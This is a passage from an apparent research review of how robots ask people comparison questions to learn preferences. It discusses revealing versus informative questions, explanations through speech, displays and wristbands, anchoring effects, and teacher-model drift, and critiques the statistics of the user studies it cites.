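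Thirteen of the 18 people considered the questions about features the smartest, and the overall ranking was statistically significant (p = 0.001). One person said these questions showed that Simon understood the constraints of the task at a high level. People therefore judge how much a robot understands from the questions it asks. They did not agree on which questions taught the robot most (p = 0.94). Ten found the questions about whether a movement was right the easiest to answer, but the ranking for ease was not significant.

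Since each type of question always went with the same skill, some of the difference may be due to the skills. The questions about features also combined speech with varied movements, so it is unclear how much people would have understood from the movements alone.

### Judging the robot's confidence from videos

Habibian and colleagues tested movements alone in an online survey of 50 people. The robot was the arm from their simulations, with the same three features, shortened here to height, ball and bowl. The robot was unsure only about height in one scenario, and about both height and the ball in the other. Participants read a description of the features and answered questions to check their understanding. They then watched six sets of videos in random order, three sets for each scenario. Each set showed three revealing questions. After each set, participants rated how well the robot understood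 each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood).

| Preference | Average rating, robot unsure about height | Average rating, robot unsure about height and ball |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 2.71 | 2.22 |
| Ball | 4.67 | 2.17 |
| Bowl | 4.15 | 3.57 |

In the first scenario, people rated the robot as 1.96 points more confident about the ball than about height, and 1.44 points more confident about the bowl. In the second, they rated it as 1.35 points more confident about the bowl than about height, and 1.40 points more confident about the bowl than about the ball. All four differences are significant (p < 0.001). (The averages for height in the first scenario and for the bowl in the second follow from these differences.)

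This is good evidence that people can tell which features a robot is unsure about by watching what varies. But their ratings of one feature may also depend on the others. The robot was confident about the bowl in both scenarios, yet its rating for the bowl was 0.58 points lower when it was also unsure about the ball. The rating for height fell by 0.49 points, although the robot was unsure about height both times. People may have thought the second robot was more confused overall. Or the questions may have been less clear, since a robot that chooses from a limited list cannot always keep a feature exactly constant. In one question, the first movement ended directly above the bowl and the second ended a little to the left of it.

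The survey task was also easier than it would be at home, because participants were told which three features mattered and asked to rate each one. Someone watching a robot put away dishes would have to work out for themselves that height mattered and that, say, the angle of the robot's wrist did not.

The ratings also test only whether people can infer the standard deviations in the learning summary, not the means. A person could correctly say that the robot was sure about the ball without knowing whether it had learned to stay near the ball or keep away from it. The survey therefore gives no direct evidence on whether people would interpret questions A and B in the dish example differently, because those questions differ only in their means.

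### One preference at a time

Habibian and colleagues tested whether people consider a whole question or focus on one part of it. Another 50 people watched a robot that was unsure about height and distance from the ball. In one version, each question showed what the robot had learned about every preference. In the other, each question dealt with a single preference, so one might vary only the height and the next only the distance.

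| Preference | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 2.48 | 2.22 |
| Ball | 2.18 | 2.34 |
| Bowl | 3.38 | 3.66 |

The type of question made no significant difference (F(1, 49) = 0.20, p = 0.66). Habibian and colleagues conclude that people understood both types equally well. However, the researchers expect questions that show everything at once to work less well with more than three preferences.

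The test does not quite support this conclusion, because it compares ratings averaged over all three preferences (2.68 and 2.74). If one version had completely confused people and they had rated every preference at about 2.7, the result would have been the same. The test should compare how well people distinguished the bowl, which the robot understood, from the other two preferences. People rated the bowl 1.05 points above the average of the other two when the robot showed everything at once, and 1.38 points above when it dealt with one preference at a time. This difference may be due to chance, but the paper does not test it.

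People rated the robot no more confident about height when it dealt with one preference at a time. This result also fits poorly with the matching model, in which a person averages what varies over the last few questions. If only one of those questions varies the height, the average variation in height should be small and the robot should look fairly sure about it. People may have reasoned that a robot that varies the height even once must be unsure about it, but this is only a possible explanation because the paper does not report how large the differences in height were.

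### Teaching a real arm

People in the online surveys only watched, but in the first in-person study, ten people with an average age of 23 taught a real Fetch arm three tasks: stacking dishes, marking a target and sorting objects onto shelves. They taught each task twice, once with purely informative questions and once with combined questions, without knowing which was which. Half started with the informative questions. The robot asked eight questions each time, and people could answer by picking one of two movements or saying "I don't know".

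They then rated pairs of statements on a 7-point scale. The averages below are from the journal version. F measures the size of a difference relative to the variation in the ratings.

| What people rated | Informative | Combined | F(1, 78) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The questions revealed what the robot had learned | 3.12 | 5.22 | 27.81 | < 0.01 |
| The questions were easy to answer | 4.12 | 5.40 | 11.12 | < 0.01 |
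| The robot focused on specific parts of the task | 3.72 | 4.97 | 10.55 | < 0.01 |
| The learned behaviour matched their preferences | 5.47 | 5.92 | 1.44 | 0.23 |

(The preprint by Habibian and colleagues swaps the F values for revealing and focus in its table, but the averages fit the journal's version.)

These F values match an analysis that treats the 80 ratings, 40 for each type of question, as if each came from a different person. But only ten people gave the ratings, and ratings by the same person tend to be alike, so the results look more certain than they are. The difference in how revealing the questions seemed would probably remain significant in a stricter analysis. If each person counted only once, a difference of 2.10 points would be significant at the 5 percent level unless its standard deviation from person to person was more than 2.9 points, which would be unusually large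 on a 7-point scale. For ease and focus, the limit is about 1.8 points, so those differences might or might not remain significant.

People gave these ratings before they saw what the robot had learned. The robot then played back its best trajectory so they could judge whether it matched their preferences. The score of 5.22 therefore shows that people felt better informed by the combined questions, but it doesn't show whether they correctly understood what the robot had learned.

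The ratings of the final behaviour suggest that the robot learned about as well from combined questions. Taken at face value, they make it unlikely that combined questions lowered the rating by more than about 0.3 points. But the robot may have learned more slowly at first and caught up before it was rated. In the second study, it typically learned the stacking task after two to four questions, so a rating after eight would probably miss a small delay.

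A fifth pair of statements was about whether the robot improved. One said that the robot learned from people's answers and improved, and the other said that it kept asking things they thought it already knew. The combined questions scored higher here too, at 4.40 against 3.52, but people's responses to the two statements were too inconsistent to analyse. Habibian and colleagues suggest that people interpreted the statements in different ways. Both statements might also be true of a robot that asks revealing questions, because after it has learned the task, it keeps asking questions to show people what it knows.

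The researchers also measured how far the features of each pair of options were from those of the behaviour the robot eventually learned. With combined questions, this distance shrank over the eight questions in all three tasks, while with informative questions it often stayed large. This confirms that the robot asked the kind of questions it was designed to ask, but it doesn't show how people understood them.

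Some participants said they did not know which part of a question to focus on. One movement might get the height right but fail to stack the dishes, while the other might stack them at the wrong height. Habibian and colleagues expected people to choose based on the preference that mattered more to them, but some found this confusing. Question D in the dish example has the same problem.

### Could people tell what the robot had not learned?

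The second in-person study tested whether people's impressions were correct. Ten new people, with an average age of 25, taught the arm to put a cup on a shelf. The arm had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to use, and whether to put the cup at the front or the back. The researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup the person wanted. After 12 questions, people rated how well the arm had learned each preference, from 1 (never learned it) to 7 (fully understood it).

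With informative questions, the average rating was 4.50 for the shelf and 4.15 for the position on the shelf, although the robot had learned both. The ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.79 and 2.13. If everyone had picked a number from 1 to 7 at random, the average would have been 4 and the standard deviation 2. So some people must have been fairly sure that the robot had learned these preferences and others fairly sure that it had not, although the paper describes people as undecided. With combined questions, the averages rose to 6.05 and 6.60, and people agreed much more closely.

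The cup is the crucial test, because questions that simply made the robot look competent could also produce those two high ratings. The text says that people who saw the combined questions correctly recognised that the robot had not learned which cup to pick up. But the appendix gives an average rating of 6.75 for the cup, which would mean that almost everybody thought it had. The row for the cup has the same averages, standard deviations and t value as the row for how interpretable the questions were, so somebody probably copied the wrong figures into the table.

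Another figure in the appendix supports this explanation. Habibian and colleagues report an overall F of 5.03 for the effect of question type on the three ratings. If the cup had scored 6.75 with combined questions and 4.45 with informative ones, the averages and standard deviations in the table would imply an F of at least 12. A low rating for the cup with combined questions would lower the F, because it would partly cancel the higher ratings for the other two preferences. So the claim in the text is more likely to be right than the table. But if so, the paper gives no usable figure for the one preference the robot had not learned, and readers can't tell how clearly people recognised that it hadn't learned it.

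### When to let the robot work alone

The same ten people also taught the arm to stack dishes. The robot asked at most 12 questions, and after each one people could stop teaching and deploy it. The robot usually met the earlier standard for readiness, a regret below 0.2, after two to four questions.

People answered all 12 informative questions without choosing to deploy the robot, but deployed it after about six combined questions. This is the paper's most persuasive result because it measures what people did rather than how they felt about the questions. The paper gives no statistical test, but a difference this consistent is hard to explain by chance, even with ten people. On average, each person answered at least six fewer combined questions, although they still answered a few more than they needed to. The people who taught Simon with spoken questions also kept teaching it after it had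 finished learning.

The measurements have some gaps. One participant changed their preferences several times, so it was unclear when that robot was ready. Calculating regret also requires knowing each person's true preferences, and the paper does not explain how the researchers knew them. It says they did not have access to these preferences in the first study.

More importantly, the robot always became ready early on, so anyone who waited until the fifth question would usually have been right to deploy it, whatever their reason. The two movements in a combined question tend to become more similar as the questions go on, and people may have stopped because they saw little difference between them. To test whether people were judging what the robot had learned, the researchers would need to include robots that had become confident about the wrong behaviour. The movements these robots showed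 would also become similar, so only people who understood the questions would refuse to deploy them.

### Comparisons that the studies leave out

All the human evidence for combined questions comes from Habibian and colleagues' laboratory, and only 20 people taught the real robot arm. Dennler and colleagues' study, described earlier, tested a different method.

The online surveys used only revealing questions, and the in-person studies compared only informative and combined ones, so no group taught the real arm with purely revealing questions. Adding such a group would show how much more slowly a robot learns from a person when it ignores information gain, and whether considering information gain makes the combined questions any less clear.

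No one in the surveys saw informative questions either, so it is unclear how badly the same viewers would have misread them. An easy way to find out would be to show people videos of A and B and ask whether the robot knows where the dishes go. If most people thought both robots knew, one of the matching model's central predictions would be wrong. Adding D would show whether people mistake a question about a trade-off for confusion about stacking.

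The most important missing comparison is with a robot that asks informative questions and then plays back the behaviour it has learned so far. In the first in-person study, the robot did this once, at the end. If it did so after every answer, people would watch three movements per round instead of two, but they would see directly where the robot now puts the dishes. A single movement would not show how sure the robot was, though it could show its uncertainty by playing back two behaviours it still considered plausible.

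Playback might not be enough. When Dennler and colleagues let people start it by pressing a button, people still felt that the robot adapted to them less when it asked informative questions, though they may have seldom pressed the button. If regular playback also let people deploy the stacking robot after about six questions, a designer could get the same benefit without a model of the observer or a trade-off weight.

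## Should the robot say what it knows instead of showing it in a question?

The robot could play back learned behaviour, speak, draw on a screen or squeeze the person's wrist to convey what it has learned without changing its questions. It can then choose every question purely for information gain and use the separate channel to correct the person's beliefs about what it knows.

Saying what it knows would let the robot ask question D without looking confused about stacking. D teaches the robot most when it doesn't know whether the person would give up stacking for height. The robot could ask D and add, "I know you want the dishes stacked, but I don't know whether height matters more to you." The learning summary leaves out this kind of doubt, so a robot that relies on revealing questions can't express it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman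 and Shah, 2021) argues more generally that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they can see the gaps in its understanding of the reward.

Speaking has drawbacks too. The robot needs a word for each feature, which is easy for height but not for a feature inside a neural network. It also has to be right about what it doesn't know, since a false statement could mislead the person more than a vague question would. And the person has to listen to the statement, remember it and believe it, even if the next movement leaves a dish off the stack.

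### Screens, headsets and wristbands

The 2023 survey by Habibian and colleagues compares the available channels. Screens can carry a lot of detail, but they draw people's eyes away from the robot and show movements in only two dimensions. An augmented-reality headset draws the same information onto the real scene. In one comparison the survey cites, people made as many errors spotting wrong movements with a headset as with a screen, though they found the headset more natural. People can hear speech wherever they are looking, and Struckmeier and colleagues found in 2019 that short, focused explanations helped people identify a robot's errors more accurately than longer ones. A wristband can get someone's attention while they are doing something else, but can convey only simple messages, such as "I need help".

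Habibian and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by correcting its movements by hand. Each person used three versions. In one, they could judge what the arm had learned only from its movements. In another, a screen showed the points the arm had learned to reach, in green if it was confident and red if it was unsure. In the third, a headset showed the points in their real positions, and an inflatable wristband squeezed the person's wrist when the arm approached a point it was unsure about.

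With movements alone, people misjudged which chair leg the robot was working on 35 percent of the time, so they "corrected" a part of the task it wasn't attempting. With either display, they judged correctly in every trial. The robot also made smaller errors after lessons with a display, and the smallest after lessons with the headset and wristband. But people liked the screen best overall, and several complained that the headset was heavy and uncomfortable.

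The displays conveyed much the same information as the learning summary. The robot trained several neural networks, displayed their average as the learned point, and used their disagreement to decide whether it was unsure. If all the networks agreed on the wrong place, the point would be green, but the person could still see the error. The study supports explicit displays, but it did not compare them with revealing questions, because the robot that relied on movement had not chosen its movements to show what it had learned.

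*Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) used a headset and wristband to help people decide when to stop teaching. In the paper's example, a person uses a joystick to guide a robot arm that is putting away a cup. The robot already knows that the cup belongs on a shelf, but not which one. The headset shows a path to each likely shelf, and the paths change colour and transparency as the robot's belief changes. This resembles a revealing question, except that the robot doesn't have to perform the movements and the person doesn't have to choose between them. When the robot needs help, the wristband squeezes the person's wrist and vibrates along the direction in which guidance would be most useful, such as up or down.

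The participants were also doing another task. Compared with versions that used a single channel, the combination reduced the time they spent watching the robot and kept them from teaching it things it had already learned. So a display can address the same problem as the combined questions that led people to deploy the stacking robot sooner. But Mullen and colleagues' robot chose between a few goals it knew in advance. It would be harder to show visually a belief about how much somebody cares about height compared with stacking.

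### Telling the person what to look at

A sentence needs less equipment than any of these displays. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues begin a series of questions with one. The robot has already seen demonstrations of the task in which the teacher attended to some features and neglected others. It works out which features the teaching left unclear, corrects its belief about them, and asks the person to focus on them.

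The method for finding the unclear features comes from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). The robot measures how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next. A teacher who is attending to stacking will stack the dishes every time, but a height the teacher isn't thinking about will vary. The robot judges whether a feature varies a lot by using simulations of teachers who optimise the feature and teachers who ignore it. A language model helps set aside features that probably don't matter, such as the distance to an apple. Large variation could mean either that the teacher was distracted or that they didn't care about the feature, so the robot has to ask.

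In that earlier work, the robot named the unclear features and asked for more demonstrations. People gave more informative demonstrations after hearing this than without guidance or after only watching the robot's behaviour. This is some evidence that telling works better than showing, although the people who only watched did not see pairs of movements chosen to reveal the robot's uncertainty.

*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. If the robot learned from the original demonstrations in the usual way, it might conclude from the drifting height that height hardly matters. It would then have to spend its first questions undoing this mistake. To avoid this, Merker and colleagues approximate the robot's belief by a bell curve over the preference weights and edit it in three ways:

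- For well-taught features, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For unclear features, it makes the belief flat, so that no weight is more likely than another within the permitted range.
- For features that probably don't matter, it centres the belief on zero. The language model votes ten times on each feature, and the belief is narrower when more of the votes call the feature irrelevant.

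The robot then chooses questions by information gain. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the unclear features, so its questions tend to test those features without further instruction.

The sentence changes how the robot interprets the answers. In the study with people, it said that the robot was uncertain about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asked them to focus on that feature. The robot assumes that they do so. In the noisy choice model, it replaces the single β with an attention weight β_l for each feature l:

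P(q = ξ₁ | Q, θ) = exp(Σ β_l θ_l f_l(ξ₁)) / [exp(Σ β_l θ_l f_l(ξ₁)) + exp(Σ β_l θ_l f_l(ξ₂))]

The sums run over the features. Without the sentence, every feature has the same attention weight, and the formula is the ordinary noisy choice model. With it, the named features keep that weight and all the others get zero, so the robot treats the answer as if the other features did not exist.

### Better learning from fewer questions

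Merker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying a cup of coffee near a laptop. They made one or two of the four important features unclear, in every possible combination, which gave 20 cases. They scored the robot by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest.

Averaged over all cases, the edited belief outperformed standard active learning by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The paper's headline figure of 30.8 percent is the largest gap in any single case, after four questions about the stove. Aiming questions at the unclear features while keeping the misleading belief worked less well, so much of the benefit came from correcting the belief.

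When the robot used both the edited belief and the sentence, it learned about as well as with the edited belief alone if two features were unclear. If only one was unclear, it did well at first and then got worse. When the robot kept its original belief and only added the sentence, its performance levelled off below that of standard active learning.

Merker and colleagues explain that answers about the named feature don't show how to balance it against the others. In the dish example, a person told to focus on height may answer "low" every time, and the robot will give height more and more weight. But θ can't be longer than 1, so if the height weight reaches −0.95, the stacking weight can't go below about −0.31. The person's true weights are −0.6 for height and −0.8 for stacking. The robot has correctly learned that low is better, but it may now leave a dish off the stack to keep it low.

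The user study gave a more favourable result. Twelve people, with an average age of 24, answered questions about the coffee task on a computer. Each tried all four combinations of the original or edited belief with or without the sentence. In each combination, they taught the robot twice, once when the distance to the laptop was unclear and once when the distance to the person was unclear, answering ten questions each time.

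Both parts of the method, the edited belief (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001) and the sentence (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001), significantly improved what the robot learned. Each helped by about the same amount on its own, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002 for the interaction).

The sentence on its own helped real people but not simulated ones, probably because the simulated people attended to every feature equally unless the robot told them otherwise. Real people can't easily watch a cup's angle, its height and two distances at once, so they have more to gain from being told where to look. They also answered only ten questions, while the harm in the simulations built up over a longer series.

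The effects are large for a study of 12 people, but the design made them easier to find. Everyone had the same four objectives, which the researchers had stated in advance. The faulty demonstrations came from one simulated teacher and were the same for everyone, so the study doesn't show how much the benefit varies between teachers. The robot also received the correct list of unclear features. In the simulations, where it had to work out the list itself, it sometimes included a well-taught feature, discarded good information about it, and had to learn it again. In a kitchen, the same mistake would also make the robot say something false about what it had learned.

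Listening to the sentence did not seem to be a burden. On a standard scale from 0 to 100, people rated the workload of the questions at about 17 with the sentence and about 25 without it (p = 0.002). They also found the questions easier to answer with the sentence (p = 0.002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026). But when they ranked all four versions, they did not significantly prefer the ones with the sentence. Some liked knowing what to look at, while others wanted to balance the features themselves.

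Editing the robot's belief aimed its questions at the unclear feature, but had no significant effect on how well people understood the purpose of the questions (p = 0.38). People found the questions clearer only when the robot named the feature. This suggests that people may not be able to work out what a robot is unsure about just by watching. The comparison is not decisive, because the sample is small, the robot had not chosen these questions to be revealing, and other features could vary between the options.

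The study also did not measure human error. The ratings were about the purpose of the questions, and nobody had to say what the robot had learned. Someone who hears the sentence "I'm uncertain about height" still doesn't know whether the robot leans towards high or low, or where it thinks the dishes go.

### What if people don't attend as instructed?

The robot's assumption about attention can be wrong, and then the attention weights cause errors. Suppose the robot says it is unsure about height and shows question D. The person wants the dishes carried high, with θ = (−0.8, +0.6), and ignores the instruction to think only about height. At β = 5, they pick the low trajectory 73 percent of the time because it is the only one that stacks the dishes.

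A robot that considered both features would learn little from this answer and would be only 58 percent sure that the person prefers low. But this robot has set the attention weight for stacking to zero, so it attributes the choice to height alone and becomes 95 percent sure that the person prefers low, which is wrong.

The assumption also changes which questions look informative. When the robot ignores stacking, only the difference in height matters, so D's information gain rises from 0.15 bits to 0.72, the same as A's and B's. The robot then has no reason to avoid D, even though D is the only one of the three whose answer becomes misleading if the person also thinks about stacking.

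The simplest protection is to hold the other features constant. In question A, both trajectories stack the dishes, so it doesn't matter whether the person attends to stacking. Question A also has the highest revealing score, so even a robot that can speak may do better if it uses that score to break ties.

The robot could also reduce the other attention weights without setting them to zero. If it halved the weight for stacking, the answer "low" to question D would make it 79 percent sure instead of 95. Merker and colleagues note that partial reductions are easy to simulate, but that finding the right amount requires studies with people. They also suggest widening the person's attention as the robot resolves the unclear features, which might prevent the late decline in the simulations.

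Their own study did not check what people paid attention to. The improvement in learning suggests that many participants followed the instruction at least partly. However, one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to weigh everything. A follow-up could include pairs in which the named feature favours one option and everything else favours the other. The answers would show how many people set the other features aside.

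### Asking for the reason behind a choice

The robot can ask what the person considered, rather than tell them what to consider. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a simulated self-driving car shows the person two ways of driving, asks which is better, and then asks which feature was most responsible for the preference. The researchers assume that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward between the two options. A feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference in its value between the options.

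In question D, for example, this second answer would help a robot that is unsure about trade-offs. Someone with θ = (−0.96, −0.28) would usually say "stacking", and someone with θ = (−0.28, +0.96) would usually say "height".

But the model treats the choice and the reason as independent once θ is known, and it uses only the size of each feature's contribution, not its sign. Suppose the robot is again unsure whether θ is (−0.8, −0.6) or (−0.8, +0.6). A person picks the low, stacked trajectory in D and says it was because of the height. A listener would conclude that the person prefers low trajectories. Under the model, however, both candidates are equally likely to name height, so the robot remains only 58 percent sure of this preference. The researchers mention an alternative that would fix this, in which people name only features that favour the option they chose.

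Even with the simpler model, simulated users taught the car faster when they gave reasons. In a pilot study, real people's choices fitted the noisy choice model much better when they had to name a feature, with a β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. For a difference in reward of 0.6, this would raise the chance of picking the better option from 72 to 97 percent. People may have thought more carefully, but the car also favoured pairs that differed in only a few features, to make the reasons useful, and such pairs are easier to compare.

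Ten students then answered 20 questions of each kind. When they compared the two ways of driving in ten new situations, they chose the one learned with reasons 74 percent of the time. They also tended to agree that naming features gave them more insight into how the car worked, with an average rating of 5.9 out of 7. A list of possible reasons is useful because it shows people which features the robot can take into account. If a person wants the robot to avoid clattering and noise isn't on the list, they know that answering more questions won't teach it to do so. But the list doesn't show what the robot has learned about each feature, so the rating isn't evidence that people understood its belief accurately.

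People need to be able to skip the second question. In the simulations, the car learned better when users could say "I don't know" if no feature stood out. Surprisingly, the benefit disappeared when the car also accounted for this option when choosing its questions. The researchers suspect that the option interacts badly with volume removal, the scoring rule they used.

### Explanations in both directions

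*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a study by Yuan and colleagues of two-way value alignment, in which the robot and the person each try to learn what the other takes the goals to be. In a computer game, robot scouts explore an area for a human user, but only the user knows how much each goal matters. At each step, the scouts propose a plan and explain it in a way that reveals their current estimate of the user's values. The user gives feedback on both the plan and the explanation, and the scouts revise their estimate before the next proposal.

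The scouts assume that the user is trying to teach them, so they can learn more from the feedback than they could from a person who only reacted to each plan. They also track which explanations are useful to the user during the game. A household robot could similarly say, "I plan to carry the dishes low because I think you're worried about breaking them." The person could then correct the plan, the reason or both.

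According to *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Yuan and colleagues compared the robots' estimate of the values with the true values, and the users' estimate of what the robots had learned with what the robots had actually learned. They found evidence that both sides were learning. The first measure is close to regret and the second to human error, which is missing from Merker and colleagues' study. But the scouts always explained themselves as they proposed plans, so it is hard to tell how the same users would have done if they had only seen well-chosen options.

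### Can a stated belief change the answer?

If the robot says, "I think you want the dishes carried low," the person may agree because the robot said so. Psychologists call this anchoring. The robot would count the answer as independent evidence for its belief, state the belief more confidently, and perhaps get even more agreement.

For example, suppose the robot states this belief before asking question A, and the person goes along with it 30 percent of the time regardless of preference. At β = 5, someone who prefers high then picks low 33 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. If the person answers "low", a robot that doesn't know about the anchoring is still 95 percent sure that they prefer low, when it would be only 74 percent sure if it knew.

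Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested this danger in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, using a model that was learning to predict whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The model asked participants about the cases it was least sure of. One group saw only each person's details and judged the income. A second group also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a bar chart of the features that had influenced it most. The analysis covered 36 online workers, 12 in each group, who each taught both a model that was just starting to learn and one that had nearly finished.

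| What participants saw | Agreement with the model (early, late) | Correct answers (early, late) | Workload from 1 to 5 (early, late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 55%, 48% | 67%, 54% | 2.08, 2.25 |
| Details and prediction | 58%, 56% | 62%, 59% | 2.71, 2.67 |
| Details, prediction and explanation | 63%, 60% | 63%, 55% | 3.00, 3.14 |

The effect of explanations depended on how well participants had done in a practice round, which the averages don't show. Those who had done well gave better answers when they saw explanations than when they saw only predictions. Those who had done badly gave worse answers and were more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong (p = 0.05 for the difference between the two kinds of participant). This is weak evidence, because each group had only 12 people, and the anchoring did not significantly reduce what the model learned. But it suggests that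 explanations are more persuasive to people who are less able to find mistakes in them.

Explanations also led people to trust the beginner model less than the nearly finished one, as they should have. Predictions alone did not have this effect. A teacher who can tell the two models apart can better decide when to stop teaching. The extra workload was significant only for participants who already knew something about AI, perhaps because they studied the charts more carefully. Merker and colleagues' sentence reduced workload, probably because people heard one short instruction for ten questions and did not have to interpret a new chart each time.

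People with firm preferences about how a robot should carry dishes may be less prone to anchoring on that question than on one about income, which has a right answer they may not know. But *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* points out that people may not know what they want until they see it. It cites earlier work in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they did, but actually preferred a more defensive one. Someone who has never thought about how high a robot should carry dishes has little basis for questioning the robot's suggestion. Features that people haven't thought about may also be the ones they neglect in their demonstrations, and so the ones the robot most needs to ask about.

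What the robot says therefore matters. "I'm unsure about height" doesn't favour either answer, though it may make height seem more important than it is. If the robot says "I think you want them low", the person can correct it but might also just accept it. Ghai and colleagues suggest leaving the model's judgement out of the explanation, or asking people to answer before they see the explanation. A robot could ask A, record the answer, and only then say what it has learned. The person could still follow its progress, and the statement couldn't influence that answer, though it could influence the next one. It also couldn't help the person decide what to look at before answering.

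Revealing questions could also cause anchoring, though less obviously. The robot doesn't indicate which option it favours, so the person can't simply agree with it, but both options are close to the behaviour it has learned. If a nearly certain robot keeps showing stacked trajectories at heights 0 and 0.3, an undecided person may start to see low heights as normal. They may also assume that the robot has a good reason for never showing anything higher. This risk grows as the questions reveal the robot's belief more clearly.

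An experiment could separate this effect from real preferences by assigning the robot's belief at random, whether or not it was correct. Half the participants would meet a robot that believed it should carry dishes low, and half a robot that believed it should carry them high. Within each half, one group would see informative questions, a second would see revealing ones, a third would see informative questions after a sentence naming the unclear feature, and a fourth would see informative questions after a sentence stating the robot's belief. At the end, everyone would answer question A without any comment from the robot. Because the beliefs were assigned at random, any tendency to choose the robot's preferred height would be evidence of anchoring.

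Participants should also say what they think the robot has learned, so that the researchers can compare each method's benefit with its bias. The study would need about 140 people in each group, far more than earlier studies had, for the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in mistaken answers from 5 to 15 percent. An online version with videos could recruit that many people. It could also use participants' own preferences, because with random assignment the researchers don't need to know them in advance.

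## What does a teacher gain from knowing what the robot knows?

In the methods described so far, the robot chooses every comparison and the person only answers. In Mirenzi and Admoni's method, the person builds a pair of trajectories and says which is better, and the robot learns from the pair. Because the person knows the goal, they can choose comparisons that the robot could not have known to choose. But to choose well, they need to know what the robot has already learned. In the earlier methods, an outdated idea of what the robot knows mainly affects when the person stops teaching, but here it also slows the robot's learning.

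### How much one comparison can teach

Mirenzi and Admoni's analysis assumes that people never make mistakes, so each comparison rules out every θ that disagrees with it. If a fraction m of the robot's belief remains, the comparison has given the robot −log₂ m bits. Ruling out half the belief gives 1 bit, and ruling out three quarters gives 2. Bits from successive comparisons add up.

With two features, θ has two weights and a length of 1, so every candidate is a point on a circle. Suppose the robot knows only that the person wants the dishes stacked. The remaining candidates form a half-circle. A person at one end cares only about carrying the dishes low, a person in the middle cares only about stacking them, and a person at the other end cares only about carrying them high.

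The robot's best question, A, compares two trajectories that both stack the dish, one low and one high. Either answer leaves 90 degrees, half of the belief, so A gives 1 bit. Suppose the person cares mostly about carrying the dishes low, with θ = (−0.28, −0.96). As the teacher, they can show a low trajectory that doesn't stack the dish and a high one that does, and say that the low one is better. Only someone who cares more about a low height than about stacking would say this, so the comparison leaves 45 degrees, a quarter of the belief, and gives 2 bits.

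The robot could have asked about the same pair, but without knowing the answer in advance. It would have had a one in four chance of gaining 2 bits and a three in four chance of gaining only 0.42, for an average of 0.81. In general, the expected gain is

expected bits = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂ (1 − m)

which is never more than 1 and reaches 1 only when the question splits the belief in half. This limit applies to any method that chooses a two-option question without knowing the goal, including information gain, and mistakes by the person only lower the gain. A question with more possible answers has a higher limit. Somebody who ranks four movements can give 24 different answers, so the limit is about 4.6 bits.

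A teacher can't always choose a more informative comparison than the robot. If the robot knows nothing, its belief covers the whole circle, and any comparison removes exactly half of it. A person with θ = (−0.8, −0.6) cares more about stacking than height, so they couldn't truthfully rank the pair above in the same way. With only the four corner trajectories to choose from, their best comparison is A, which gives 1 bit of information.

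The teacher's advantage is a founding result of machine teaching, the study of how someone who knows the answer should choose examples for a learner. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) gives the example of a learner that has to find a threshold. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. If each question halves the range of possible speeds, the robot needs five questions to narrow that range to 0.4 metres per second. A teacher who wants 7.3 needs only two comparisons, one ruling out speeds below 7.1 and the other ruling out speeds above 7.5. For a range ten times narrower, the robot needs three more questions, while the teacher still needs only two comparisons.

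It also matters which candidates a comparison removes. Mirenzi and Admoni measure learning by alignment with the true weights, averaged over the remaining candidates. A comparison that delivers b bits changes it by

change in alignment = (2^b − 1) × (current alignment − average alignment of the removed candidates)

In the dish example, Question A raises alignment from 0.18 to 0.79, and the teacher's comparison raises it from 0.18 to 0.97. The first factor is three times as large for the teacher's comparison, but the gain is only about 1.3 times as large, because the extra candidates the comparison removes are closer to the truth.

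### When the teacher's picture is out of date

A teacher can judge comparisons only against what they think the robot believes. Mirenzi and Admoni use the term "teacher-model drift" for the gap between what the teacher thinks the robot believes and what it actually believes. This gap arises whenever the robot's belief changes in a way the teacher did not see or predict, as in the household where two people taught the robot about the same mug.

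Suppose the person in the dish example has a partner with the same preferences, who was out when the person taught the robot the 2-bit comparison. The partner still thinks the robot has 180 degrees of doubt, but it has only 45. The drift is log₂(180/45), or 2 bits. Because the partner has the same goal and the same picture of the robot that the person started with, the partner will choose the same comparison and expect it to give the robot 2 bits, but the robot will learn nothing. Question A would be wasted too, because the robot has already ruled out everyone who prefers high.

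The partner's picture contains every candidate the robot still considers, plus some it has ruled out. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that in this situation

bits delivered ≥ bits the teacher expects − drift

The drift rises by exactly the bits in any comparison the teacher misses. When the teacher makes a comparison, the drift falls by exactly the difference between the bits they expected the robot to gain and the bits it gained. The partner's wasted comparison therefore brings the drift back to 0, but it uses up a round of teaching.

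The proof shows that the teacher can lose information because of drift, but not how much they usually lose. If several people have taught the robot about different things, the drift may be large even though the next comparison is still useful. The account is also exact only when comparisons rule candidates out completely. Under the noisy choice model, they only make some candidates less likely.

### Two ways to correct the picture

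The robot can reduce drift with an understanding statement, in which it shows the teacher two trajectories and marks the one it believes the teacher would prefer. The teacher then rules out every candidate for what the robot has learned that would rank the two the other way.

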